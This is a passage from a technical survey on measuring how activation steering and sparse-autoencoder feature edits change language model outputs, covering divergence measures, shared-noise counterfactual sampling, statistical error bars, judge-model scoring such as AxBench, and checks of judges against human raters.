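$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p'(\cdot \mid y_{<i}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid y_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

The researcher samples answers from the edited model, runs the original and edited models over those fixed texts, and adds up the divergences at each token. This measures the edit's effect in contexts that the edited model produces. The total grows with the length of the answer, so the average per token is worth reporting too.

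### How often unedited answers differ

Many evaluations compare an edited answer with an unedited one. In the three-token example, independently sampled edited and unedited tokens differ in 69% of pairs. But two independent samples from the unedited model already differ in 54% of pairs, because they match with probability $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$. This comparison therefore makes the edit's effect look much larger than it is.

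Subtracting 54 from 69 doesn't solve the problem, because it gives 15 points when the edit moved 30 points of probability. The result can even be negative. If an edit made the model so predictable that its probabilities were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), its samples would differ from the unedited model's in only 41% of pairs, while two samples from the unedited model differ in 54%.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) steered each sampled feature on three prompts at a temperature of 0.7. A judge model then rated, from 1 to 5, how the steered text compared with the unsteered text in its relation to the feature's concept, with 3 meaning no difference. A score of 4 or more counted as success. Some pairs could score 4 or more by chance, and having the judge rate pairs of unsteered texts would show how often this happens.

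Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls such a check a null test. Kaplan studied fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, but the test works for any edit. Each of 40 model configurations answered the same questions about self-interested behaviour twice, with nothing changed in between. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

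### Gumbel counterfactual generation

A null test shows how large the sampling noise is. A researcher can remove much of that noise from the comparison by using the same random numbers to choose each token in both models. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* by separating the model's calculation from those random numbers.

The separation relies on the Gumbel-max trick. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number $g_v$ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail to the right. It adds these numbers to the logits and picks the token with the highest total:

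$$y = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + g_v)$$

The trick then picks each token with exactly its probability, so it is another way of sampling. But it puts all the randomness in the numbers $g_v$, which a program can reuse.

With shared noise, the edited and unedited models use the same $g_v$ at each position. Each model still samples from its own distribution, and only the pairing of their outputs changes. If the edit does nothing, the two texts are identical. In the three-token example, the models' tokens agree 31% of the time with independent noise and 63% with shared noise. No pairing method could raise agreement above 70%, because the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.30.

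Where the tokens still differ, the edit must have raised the new token's odds against the original. So whenever the unedited model chooses C, which the edit favours, the edited model chooses it too. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains this property, called counterfactual stability, with a model that picks A when A's odds are 0.6 to 0.4. If a change raises those odds to 0.7 to 0.3, the model must still pick A when it samples with the same noise.

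Shared noise also makes averages more precise. Suppose the researcher wants to estimate how much more often the edited model chooses C. The expected difference is 30 percentage points with either shared or independent noise, but sharing noise reduces the variance of one paired difference from 0.33 to 0.21, so about 36% fewer pairs give the same precision. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) found similar reductions in practice. Comparing two Llama models on computer science questions took 40% fewer samples with shared noise, and comparing more similar models took up to 75% fewer. There was no reduction when the models were very different, so the reduction is probably largest for small edits.

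They also found that running both models with the same random seed can be enough to share the noise. But sharing noise can change results that depend on the pairing, such as how often a judge model prefers one answer to the other. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first place among six models with independent noise, but only the original ranked first with shared noise.

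#### Recovering the noise behind a text

Sometimes the text already exists and no one recorded the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards to noise that could have produced it. At each position of the text, the method is:

1. Run the unedited model on the preceding words to get its logits.
2. Draw a winning total for the observed token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\ln \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$.
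3. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by its own logit, allowing only values below the winning total.
4. Subtract each token's logit from its total. The remainder is its noise.

The edited model then generates its own text using this noise, position by position. If that text is longer than the original, the program draws new noise for the extra tokens.

The table below shows one position where the unedited model output A. The logits are the logarithms of the example's probabilities, so the shift in step 2 is zero.

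| Token | Unedited logit | Total drawn | Recovered noise | Edited logit | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.51 | 0.80 | 1.31 | −1.20 | 0.11 |
| B | −1.20 | −0.30 | 0.90 | −1.20 | −0.30 |
| C | −2.30 | −1.10 | 1.20 | −0.92 | 0.28 |

C now has the highest total, so the edited model would have written C. Many other sets of noise could also have produced A. Across all of them, the edited model keeps A in 50% of cases, switches to C in 38% and switches to B in 12%. Recovering the noise several times gives a range of counterfactual texts for the same original.

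Replaying the recovered noise with no edit is a useful check, because it should reproduce the original text exactly. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses a related procedure to rewrite student essays under a changed prompt. It multiplies the noise by an adjustable factor to control how closely the new essay follows the old one. For measurement, that factor should stay at one, because any other value changes the distribution the edited model samples from.

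#### Side effects on unrelated text

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of model edits, though none of the edits involved SAE features. They tested instruction tuning, two kinds of steering, and MEMIT, which rewrites some of a model's weights to change a single fact. One MEMIT edit changed the location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another changed where koalas live from Australia to New Zealand. The models were GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b.

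For each edit, the original model continued 500 five-word sentence openings from Wikipedia by up to 25 tokens. The team recovered the sampling noise behind each continuation and reused it to generate the edited model's version. Few of these sentences related to the edit, so a perfectly targeted edit would have left almost all of them unchanged. The team measured the change as edit distance relative to length. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

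MEMIT changed the texts least, with an edit distance of 10–15%, and the steering methods and instruction tuning changed them more. In the randomly chosen examples from GPT2-XL, each MEMIT edit left four of five continuations unchanged, while steering the model on gender changed all five, including one about the Belfast Agreement. Edit distance can exaggerate such changes, since one different word early in a sentence can change the rest of it. It also doesn't measure whether the new text is worse.

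The team then took 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed. In one sentence where the Louvre moved from Paris to Rome, its founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and its founding date from 1308 to 1108.

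The 45.4% probably overstates how often the edited model would mention Paris in fresh answers. All 75 original answers mentioned Paris, so the noise recovered from them tended to favour it. The three-token example has the same bias, since the edited model samples A 30% of the time overall but 50% of the time when the unedited model sampled A. Three of the team's 13 prompts also contained the word "Paris", which no edit could have removed.

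#### The assumed sampling mechanism

The same probabilities can produce different counterfactual texts, depending on how random numbers are turned into tokens. Another standard method lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one under a random point. If both models in the example use the same random point, they pick the same token 40% of the time when the tokens are ordered A, B, C and 70% of the time when they are ordered A, C, B, even though each model's probabilities are unchanged.

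Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that Gumbel noise is the only possibility if the model always picks the token with the highest sum of its logit and independent noise from one common distribution. That assumption comes from theories of human choice, and other mechanisms can also have counterfactual stability. Whether a particular answer would have mentioned Rome therefore depends on the chosen mechanism, and so does the share of answers that an edit leaves unchanged. The difference between the two models' average scores does not depend on it.

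### Repeated samples and independent prompts

Even with shared noise, one answer per prompt is a weak basis for an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores before doing any statistics. For an edit, let $d_i$ be the edited model's average score on prompt $i$ minus the unedited model's, with $K$ answers from each. The estimated effect is $\bar d$, the average over all $n$ prompts, and its variance is

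$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effect across prompts, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance that sampling adds to the difference between one edited and one unedited answer. Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the $\sigma^2/K$ term. Once that term is well below $\tau^2$, reducing the error much further requires more prompts.

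Treating every answer as independent ignores this limit. Suppose a researcher has 50 prompts and 20 answers per model for each. The edited model mentions the Eiffel Tower in every answer to ten prompts and never in the other 40, and the unedited model never mentions it. The effect is 20 percentage points. Counting 1,000 independent pairs gives a 95% interval of about 17.5 to 22.5 points. But the 20 answers to a prompt are all the same, so they provide no more information than one. Computing the standard error from the 50 values of $d_i$,

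$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

gives about 9 to 31 points. The narrow interval ignores the possibility that another 50 prompts would have included five or 15 where the edit works. It would be reasonable only if the researcher cared about these 50 prompts and no others.

Related prompts also should not be counted as independent samples. Kaplan's self-interest test has 30 questions with six paraphrases each, and the analysis treats them as 30 independent units rather than 180. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error. For fixed text, tokens can be grouped by passage in the same way.

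Some prompts are more likely than others to make either model mention the tower, and using the same prompts for both models cancels this variation in $d_i$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the benefit for a test of 164 programming problems. When two typical models are analyzed separately with one answer per problem, their scores must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the models by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also found that sampling noise in paired comparisons was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so several answers per prompt are often worth generating.

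Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. At temperature zero, the unedited model in the three-token example always chooses A and the edited model always chooses C, so a 30-point shift looks like a complete reversal. If the edited probabilities were (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), both models would choose A and the edit would appear to have no effect. When the property of interest depends on a single token, Miller recommends using the probabilities directly, which removes the sampling noise without changing anything else.

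When an experiment has more than two conditions, as in a sweep of steering strengths, they should all be analyzed together. To compare several language models on the same questions, Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits a single statistical model with a random effect for each question, then corrects for the number of comparisons. In a sweep, the steering strengths would replace the language models, and the prompts would replace the questions.

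A researcher who reports "no change" should also report how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan uses the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the 50 prompts above, with a standard error of 5.7 points, that is 16 points. The test could easily miss a 10-point increase in how often the model mentions the tower, however many answers the researcher sampled for each prompt.

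## Scoring generated text for the intended change

Total variation and KL divergence measure how far an edit moved the model's output, but an edit can move it a long way without producing the intended change. Measuring the intended change requires a rule that gives each answer a score, which is the $g(y)$ of the first section. Most studies generate thousands of answers and score them with a program.

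### Word lists and trained classifiers

A word list or search pattern takes the least compute of any scoring rule and gives the same result every time. But a list of Eiffel Tower terms could miss "the iron landmark by the Seine", and it would count both "I can't discuss the Eiffel Tower" and a page containing only the word "Eiffel".

*Genesis Steering* (2026), a study of activation steering in general, looked for refusals in 28,400 answers to harmless requests, using both a judge model and a pattern that matched explicit phrases, such as an apology or "I must decline". The two methods agreed on 85.2% of answers, but the judge found refusals in 46.3% and the pattern in only 34.4%. These figures imply that the judge alone found a refusal in about 13% of answers and the pattern alone in about 1.5%. Some of the judge's extra refusals may be mistakes, but many were probably refusals phrased differently.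 If an edit changes how a model phrases its refusals, a pattern may match fewer of them even when the model refuses just as often.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and can recognise wording that no list contains. In the same study, the judge and a classifier for harmful answers agreed on 94.9% of 45,200 answers to harmful requests. Agreement was high partly because harmful answers were rare. The classifier flagged 11.5% of the answers, so a program that labelled every answer harmless would have agreed with it 88.5% of the time. Of the answers that either method flagged, both flagged only about 62%.

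Classifiers that only identify a topic can also misclassify a jumble of topical words as text about the topic. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses both a classifier and the AxBench score described below, and calls AxBench the stricter test because it penalises text that contains the concept but makes no sense.

### Judge models and their errors

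A judge model works from a written description of the concept, so it can handle concepts that are hard to capture in a list, such as flattery. But it may apply the description too loosely. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards the concept "evil". Their judge, the larger Gemma 3 12B, counted the concept in more answers even at low strengths, but those answers contained only loosely related words, such as "cold" and "sad". The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions. They doubted that a finer rating scale would be enough, since such words could still earn partial credit.

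Suppose a judge correctly counts a share $a$ of the answers that contain the concept and wrongly counts a share $b$ of those that don't. If the concept appears in a share $\pi$ of all answers, the judge will report

$$\hat{\pi} = b + (a - b)\,\pi$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.05$, an edit that raises the true rate from 10% to 30% will appear to raise it from 13.5% to 30.5%, so the measured effect is 17 points instead of 20. The error is larger if the edit changes $b$. For example, if odd wording in the edited answers raises $b$ to 0.15, an edit that leaves the true rate at 10% will appear to raise it from 13.5% to 22.5%.

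*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for both of the judge's error rates in its estimates and lets them differ between parts of the test set. For a feature edit, the natural split is between answers generated with and without the edit. Estimating the error rates for each group requires a sample of human ratings.

### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built, uses a judge to compare SAE features with prompting, fine-tuning and other kinds of steering. Several later studies have reused its scoring. The procedure is:

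1. Sample 500 feature labels from Neuronpedia for each of four SAEs, covering layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each label becomes a target concept.
2. For methods that learn from examples, prepare about 72 answers that contain the concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, and about 72 ordinary answers from the model under test.
3. Steer the model on ten Alpaca Eval instructions per concept, at 14 strengths.
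4. Ask GPT-4o-mini to rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, in three separate requests.
5. Combine the three ratings into an overall score for each answer.
6. For each concept, choose the strength with the best average overall score on five of the instructions, and report the score on the other five.

The judge writes a short explanation before each rating, which worked much better in trials by Wu and colleagues than asking for the number alone. They also tried covering all the criteria in a single request, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well with fragments related to both the concept and the instruction.

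The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency ratings $c$, $i$ and $f$:

$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{i} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

with $H = 0$ if any rating is zero. Ratings of (2, 2, 1) give $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$, and (2, 1, 1) give $3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2$. The only possible scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, and 19 of the 27 combinations of ratings give 0.

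The table below applies the formula to an unedited answer and three steered answers. The natural selection example comes from Wu and colleagues, and the other two steered answers come from Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same three ratings.

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good unedited answer that doesn't mention the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Good evening" in French, followed by a warning about alcohol (concept: alcohol) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
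| Natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic attendees (concept: enjoyable experiences) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Sights of Beijing, in reply to a question about Montgomery, Alabama (concept: China) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### What the overall score hides

A score of 0 can mean that the edit did nothing or that it did too much. The unedited answer and the Beijing answer both score 0, but the first needs a stronger edit and the second a weaker one. A report should therefore give the three ratings alongside the overall score.

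Average ratings alone don't show whether the same answers did well on all three measures. For Louapre's Eiffel Tower edit, the harmonic mean of the three average ratings is 1.00, but when the harmonic mean is calculated for each answer first, the average is 0.44. Many of the answers that did well on one measure must have scored zero on another.

For the instruction rating, the judge is told to consider only whether the answer is on the topic of the request, regardless of whether it is coherent or informative. The answer about natural selection got a 1 even though it described this biological process as if it were a conference. A fluent answer could get the highest instruction rating even if all its facts were wrong.

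The concept rating doesn't measure how much of a concept the outputs cover, so an edit meant to make a model write about animals could score 2 every time even if the model only ever mentioned dogs. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) address this for concepts with many possible values, such as animals and countries. They steer the model with many points sampled from a method's representation of the concept, then check how much of the concept the outputs cover and whether they stay within it.

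Most importantly for measuring an edit, the overall score does not subtract the unedited model's score. This would matter little if unedited answers always scored zero, but some AxBench concepts, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", are so broad that ordinary answers may contain them. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scored three unedited models in an AxBench-style test with a different judge and different concepts, and the averages were between 0.15 and 0.17. The simplest solution is to score the unedited model on the same prompts and subtract that score from the edited model's.

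An unedited answer's score depends on the formula used to combine the ratings. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) rates concept and coherence from 0 to 100 and takes their arithmetic mean. A perfectly coherent unedited answer without the concept scores 50, and so does incoherent text that fully expresses the concept. A score of 60 could therefore be only 10 points better than leaving the model unedited.

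### AxBench's results

The table gives the average over the four combinations of model and layer. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method scored higher than the SAE feature, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Method | How it introduces the concept | Overall score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include it | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | Training learns a small change to the model's internal activity | 0.741 | 89.0% |
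| Full fine-tuning | Training changes all the weights (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | Training adds a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Training learns one direction to add | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| DiffMean | Adds the average difference between activity with and without the concept | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | Adds the direction of the feature with that label | 0.165 | 50.0% |
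| SAE-A | Adds the direction of the feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 48.8% |

Four other ways of computing a direction scored between 0.026 and 0.127. Clamping the SAE features instead of adding their directions lowered the features' average score to 0.088. Stronger steering lowered the instruction rating for every method.

An average of 0.165 means that at most 17% of the SAE answers scored above zero. That average is no higher than the scores Xenos and colleagues found for unedited models. The two tests are too different to conclude that the features had no effect, and the unedited model might score lower on AxBench, where several methods scored below 0.13. Without that model's score, it is hard to say how much of the 0.165 came from the edits.

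The win rates suggest that a minority of the SAE features produced most of their average score. SSV, a steering vector trained to make the example answers more likely, was one of the weakest methods. At layer 20 of the 2B model it averaged 0.001, so nearly all its answers scored zero, yet its win rate against the SAE features was 32%. Almost all of that must come from ties at zero, which count as half a win. The SAE features must therefore also have scored zero on all five test instructions for about 63% of the concepts.

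Some details of the test put SAE features at a disadvantage. For the 2B model, the SAEs came from the base version of Gemma, but the team steered the version trained to follow instructions. *MetaSteer* (2026) also raises the concern that steering studies typically rely on a single judge, sometimes from the same model family that produced the training data. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training examples and judged the answers of models trained on them. This could favour the trained methods, though probably not by enough to explain the gap between 0.165 and 0.615.

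Other comparisons also find SAE features hard to steer with. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) tested ten simple topics and plotted success against the size of the edit relative to the original activity. SAE features needed much larger edits than the best methods to reach a reasonable success rate.

### Features and labels

AxBench tests a feature and its label together, so a feature with the wrong label will score badly even if it has a strong and consistent effect on something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract patterns, and that this partly explains the low SAE scores.

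A test in AxBench suggests that feature labels don't fully explain poor steering. Its SAE-A method ignores the labels and chooses the feature that best detects a concept, using example texts marked as containing the concept or not. This raised the chance that a text with the concept scored higher than one without it from about 70% to 92%, but steering didn't improve. A feature that detects a concept well may therefore still be poor at producing it.

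Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench in May 2026 with features they had labelled differently. They used posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each pair of a feature and a tag, they measured how well the feature's activity in a post predicted the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features that did poorly on a separate test of their effect on the output, and then kept the 50 best-matching pairs.

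They clamped these features in Gemma 2 9B and scored the answers with AxBench's three ratings. On several forums, the overall score was close to AxBench's LoRA scores for that model, 0.602 and 0.580. SAE features had scored 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. Prompting with the same tags scored higher than clamping the features.

The comparison with LoRA gives the features an advantage. The LoRA results come from AxBench's original concepts, which include awkward ones such as "Layout attributes in a UI design context". Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, probably because the tags are simpler. LoRA might also have scored higher if the team had trained it on the tags. The comparison with prompting is fairer because it uses the same concepts and instructions.

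Simpler concepts can't explain the whole improvement. On the concept rating alone, the selected features scored nearly as high as prompting, while random features with Neuronpedia labels scored far below it. If the tags had only made the concepts easier to understand, prompting should have improved too, and the gap should have stayed wider. Most of the remaining difference in overall score between the selected features and prompting must therefore come from fluency and instruction following.

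To separate the choice of features from the choice of labels, Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected features their original Neuronpedia labels and compared them with random features. The selected features still steered better, even when the team selected them without testing their effect on the output, so part of the improvement came from choosing better features. The random features scored about as badly as in AxBench, so other differences between the two studies are unlikely to explain the result.

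The studies differed in how they chose the strength of the edit. Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say in the AxBench paper that they chose it separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's reply did use twice as many instructions per feature, which makes the choice of strength less noisy.

Together, the studies support AxBench's negative conclusion for features picked at random and judged by their automatic labels. That conclusion is too harsh for features matched to a concept using labelled data. It is uncertain how widely the better result holds, because the same pipeline did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

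The judge's score also depends on how the feature is labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a feature labelled "training" and asked the model to draw a house using text characters. The model built the house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A feature labelled "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, which also got 0. Both edits had an obvious effect related to the label, but the judge applied the label too literally to count it.

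### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge can also compare the answers generated with and without the edit and rate the difference. This measures the edit's effect more directly, and a concept that appears in both answers doesn't raise the edit's score.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses the relative scale from 1 to 5 described earlier and counts a score of 4 or more as success. The researchers compared a standard SAE with one trained with an extra penalty on large weights, both for Pythia-70M, a very small model. They sampled 300 features from each SAE, kept those with a valid label, and steered each one on three prompts. GPT-5.1 judged the results. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 feature-prompt pairs (6.3%) for the standard SAE and 72 of 555 (13.0%) for the one with the penalty.

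The rate doubles only if features without valid labels are excluded. All 300 features of the standard SAE had valid labels, but only 185 of the other SAE's 300 did. If the 115 unlabelled features had counted as failures, the other SAE's rate would have been 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from the standard SAE's 6.3% could easily be chance. The researchers therefore describe the improvement as conditional on a valid label.

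In some pairwise tests, the judge decides only which answer shows more of the intended property. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses this method for reasoning strategies such as backtracking, and checks the judge against human annotators. If the judge has to choose one answer, the baseline is a 50% win rate, which is what an edit with no effect should get.

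Judges can also favour an answer because of its position. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the edited answer always comes first, it will win 60% of comparisons even if the edit had no effect. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results brings that win rate back to 50%.

Rating each answer separately avoids the position problem, and it can still measure a difference if the evaluator also rates the unedited answers. *SAE++* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, reports how often a target concept appeared under each condition. The rate was 4.7% with no steering, 5.2% with a random direction and 60.9% with the strongest single SAE concept. Compared with the first two rates, the third almost certainly reflects a large effect. Four judges also scored the same outputs, which shows whether a result depends on one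 particular judge.

For most feature edits, rating the edited and unedited models' answers separately is the better default. Separate ratings show how common the concept was before the edit, and raters can follow the same instructions at every edit strength. Pairwise comparisons are more useful for subtle changes, such as a slightly warmer tone, that a coarse rating scale would miss.

### The Auto Steer study

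An edit can score high on the intended change while making the rest of the answer worse. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured this for Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, such as "be funny". Auto Steer generates examples with and without it, finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets, and chooses a new activation for each feature. It usually edits several features, so the study measures their combined effect rather than the effect of any one feature.

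The evaluation used 14 behaviours and 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Two Llama models reasoned through each question before answering, under four conditions: no steering, a prompt asking for the behaviour, Auto Steer, and both together. GPT-4o-mini rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 for behaviour and for coherence. It scored behaviour against weighted criteria that it had written for each request.

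| Model | Measure | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| | Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| | Correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| | Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| | Correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer raised the behaviour rating by about half a point in both models, but it reduced correct answers by 18 percentage points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. In the 70B model, however, prompting preserved coherence and accuracy but raised the behaviour rating by only 0.02 on average, so leaving the model unchanged would have given nearly the same balance.

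The averages also mix very different cases. Answers to exam questions are already professional, so the unsteered models scored 4.9 for that behaviour and had almost no room to improve. They scored only 1.0 for humour, and Auto Steer typically raised such behaviours to between 4 and 5. Coherence and accuracy also fell most in these cases. When Auto Steer made the 8B model humorous, coherence fell to 1.4 and only 32% of its answers were correct. With "educational", 25% were correct, no better than guessing among four options.

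Part of the drop in accuracy may be a formatting problem, because an answer without the required tag counted as wrong. But missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text, so most of them probably reflect real damage to the text. Coherence and accuracy correlated at only 0.3 across individual answers, so a coherence rating is a poor substitute for checking whether the answers are right.

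### Comparing methods at the same quality

Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength. A weaker edit might have kept most of the change in behaviour while damaging the text much less, or it might have reduced the change and the damage together. Testing this would require running Auto Steer at several strengths and plotting the intended change against the quality of the text.

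*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reduces such a sweep to a single number by holding coherence fixed. It searches for the strength at which coherence averages 80, interpolating between the nearest tested values, and reports how strongly the text shows the intended trait at that strength. Unlike a harmonic mean, this score doesn't combine trait strength with coherence, and a reader who needs better text can use the result at a coherence of 90 instead.

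Scores for the intended change can also be paired with a minimum standard for text quality. Morise used SAE features to steer a model towards seven question modes and marked the results that kept a fluency and format rating above 4.0. The best score for matching the intended mode exceeded 0.9 in four of the seven modes. Prompting did relatively well on two modes but did worse than SAE steering on the other five.

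The broadest comparison of steering and prompting so far is *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It tested a wide range of steering methods, including two that use SAE features, at varying strengths on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It rated how strongly the text expressed the concept separately from losses in fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety relative to the unedited model. In both models, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused greater losses.

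## Asking people to judge the outputs

Studies of steering rarely use human ratings as their main measure. Usually a judge model scores all the answers, and people rate a small sample to check the judge. The obvious reason is the time human rating takes. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-nano to label 1.42 million steered answers, and three people checked 600 of them. At a minute per answer, one person working full time would need almost 12 years to read all 1.42 million.

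In its 2024 study of features related to social bias, Anthropic suggested collecting human preference ratings for steered models. No one seems to have published such ratings for SAE features. The nearest equivalent is a check in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, where people compared steered and unsteered text. They judged whether the steered text showed more of a particular reasoning strategy, not which text they preferred.

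### Measures of agreement

Imagine that two people each read the same 100 steered answers and mark whether a concept is present. Both mark it present in 20 answers and absent in 60, and they disagree about the other 20. Their raw agreement is 80%, but some of that is luck. Each person marked 30 answers as containing the concept, and two people who picked 30 answers at random would agree on 58% of them, because $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

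$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.52$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The correction matters most for rare concepts. If both people marked the concept in only two answers, and each marked it alone in another four, they would agree on 92% of answers, but kappa would be only 0.29.

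Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with numerical scales. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For the two people above, it is $1 - 0.20/0.42$, or about 0.53, almost the same as kappa.

For ratings on a scale, the simplest measure is correlation, which shows whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. A judge that always scores one point below a person correlates perfectly with that person, although the two never give the same score. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the outputs. The consistency version of the ICC ignores a constant offset between raters, while another version counts it as disagreement.

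It is reasonable to ignore a constant offset in a judge's ratings when comparing the edited model's average rating with the unedited model's, because the offset cancels. Ignoring it is less safe with AxBench's overall score, which is zero if any rating is zero. A judge that is one point harsher would turn every 1 into a 0, making the overall score zero for any output that had received a 1.

Alpha and the ICC also depend on how varied the outputs are. *MetaSteer* had three judge models score outputs from seven steering methods, none of which used SAE features. Alpha was 0.81 for all the outputs together, but lower for six of the seven methods separately. It was lowest, at 0.33, for a model trained with DPO, which makes preferred answers more likely. The researchers suggest that this model's outputs expressed the concepts more subtly.

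Pooling can raise alpha even if the judges agree no more closely on any single output. With an observed disagreement of 0.2, alpha is 0.33 if the expected disagreement is 0.3, and 0.81 if it is 1.05. A test set that mixes gibberish with good answers has a large expected disagreement, so a high alpha on it is weak evidence that a judge can tell two moderately good edits apart.

### What the published checks support

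The table summarises three checks of judge models against people.

| Study | What it edits | What people rated | People | Match with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* | One SAE feature | 200 pairs of steered and unsteered texts | 3 | 82% of verdicts |
| Fan and colleagues | A learned direction | 600 answers, labelled too weak, successful or too strong | 3 | Kappa of 0.83 |
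| *MetaSteer* | Small added weights in the attention layers | 50 answers, rated with the judge's own instructions | 1 | ICC of about 0.70 |

The figures in the last column are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the judges. In the reasoning study, for example, annotators read 40 pairs for each of five strategies, such as backtracking, and agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.78. The judge's 82% is a raw percentage with no correction for chance, so comparing it directly with the 0.78 would be misleading.

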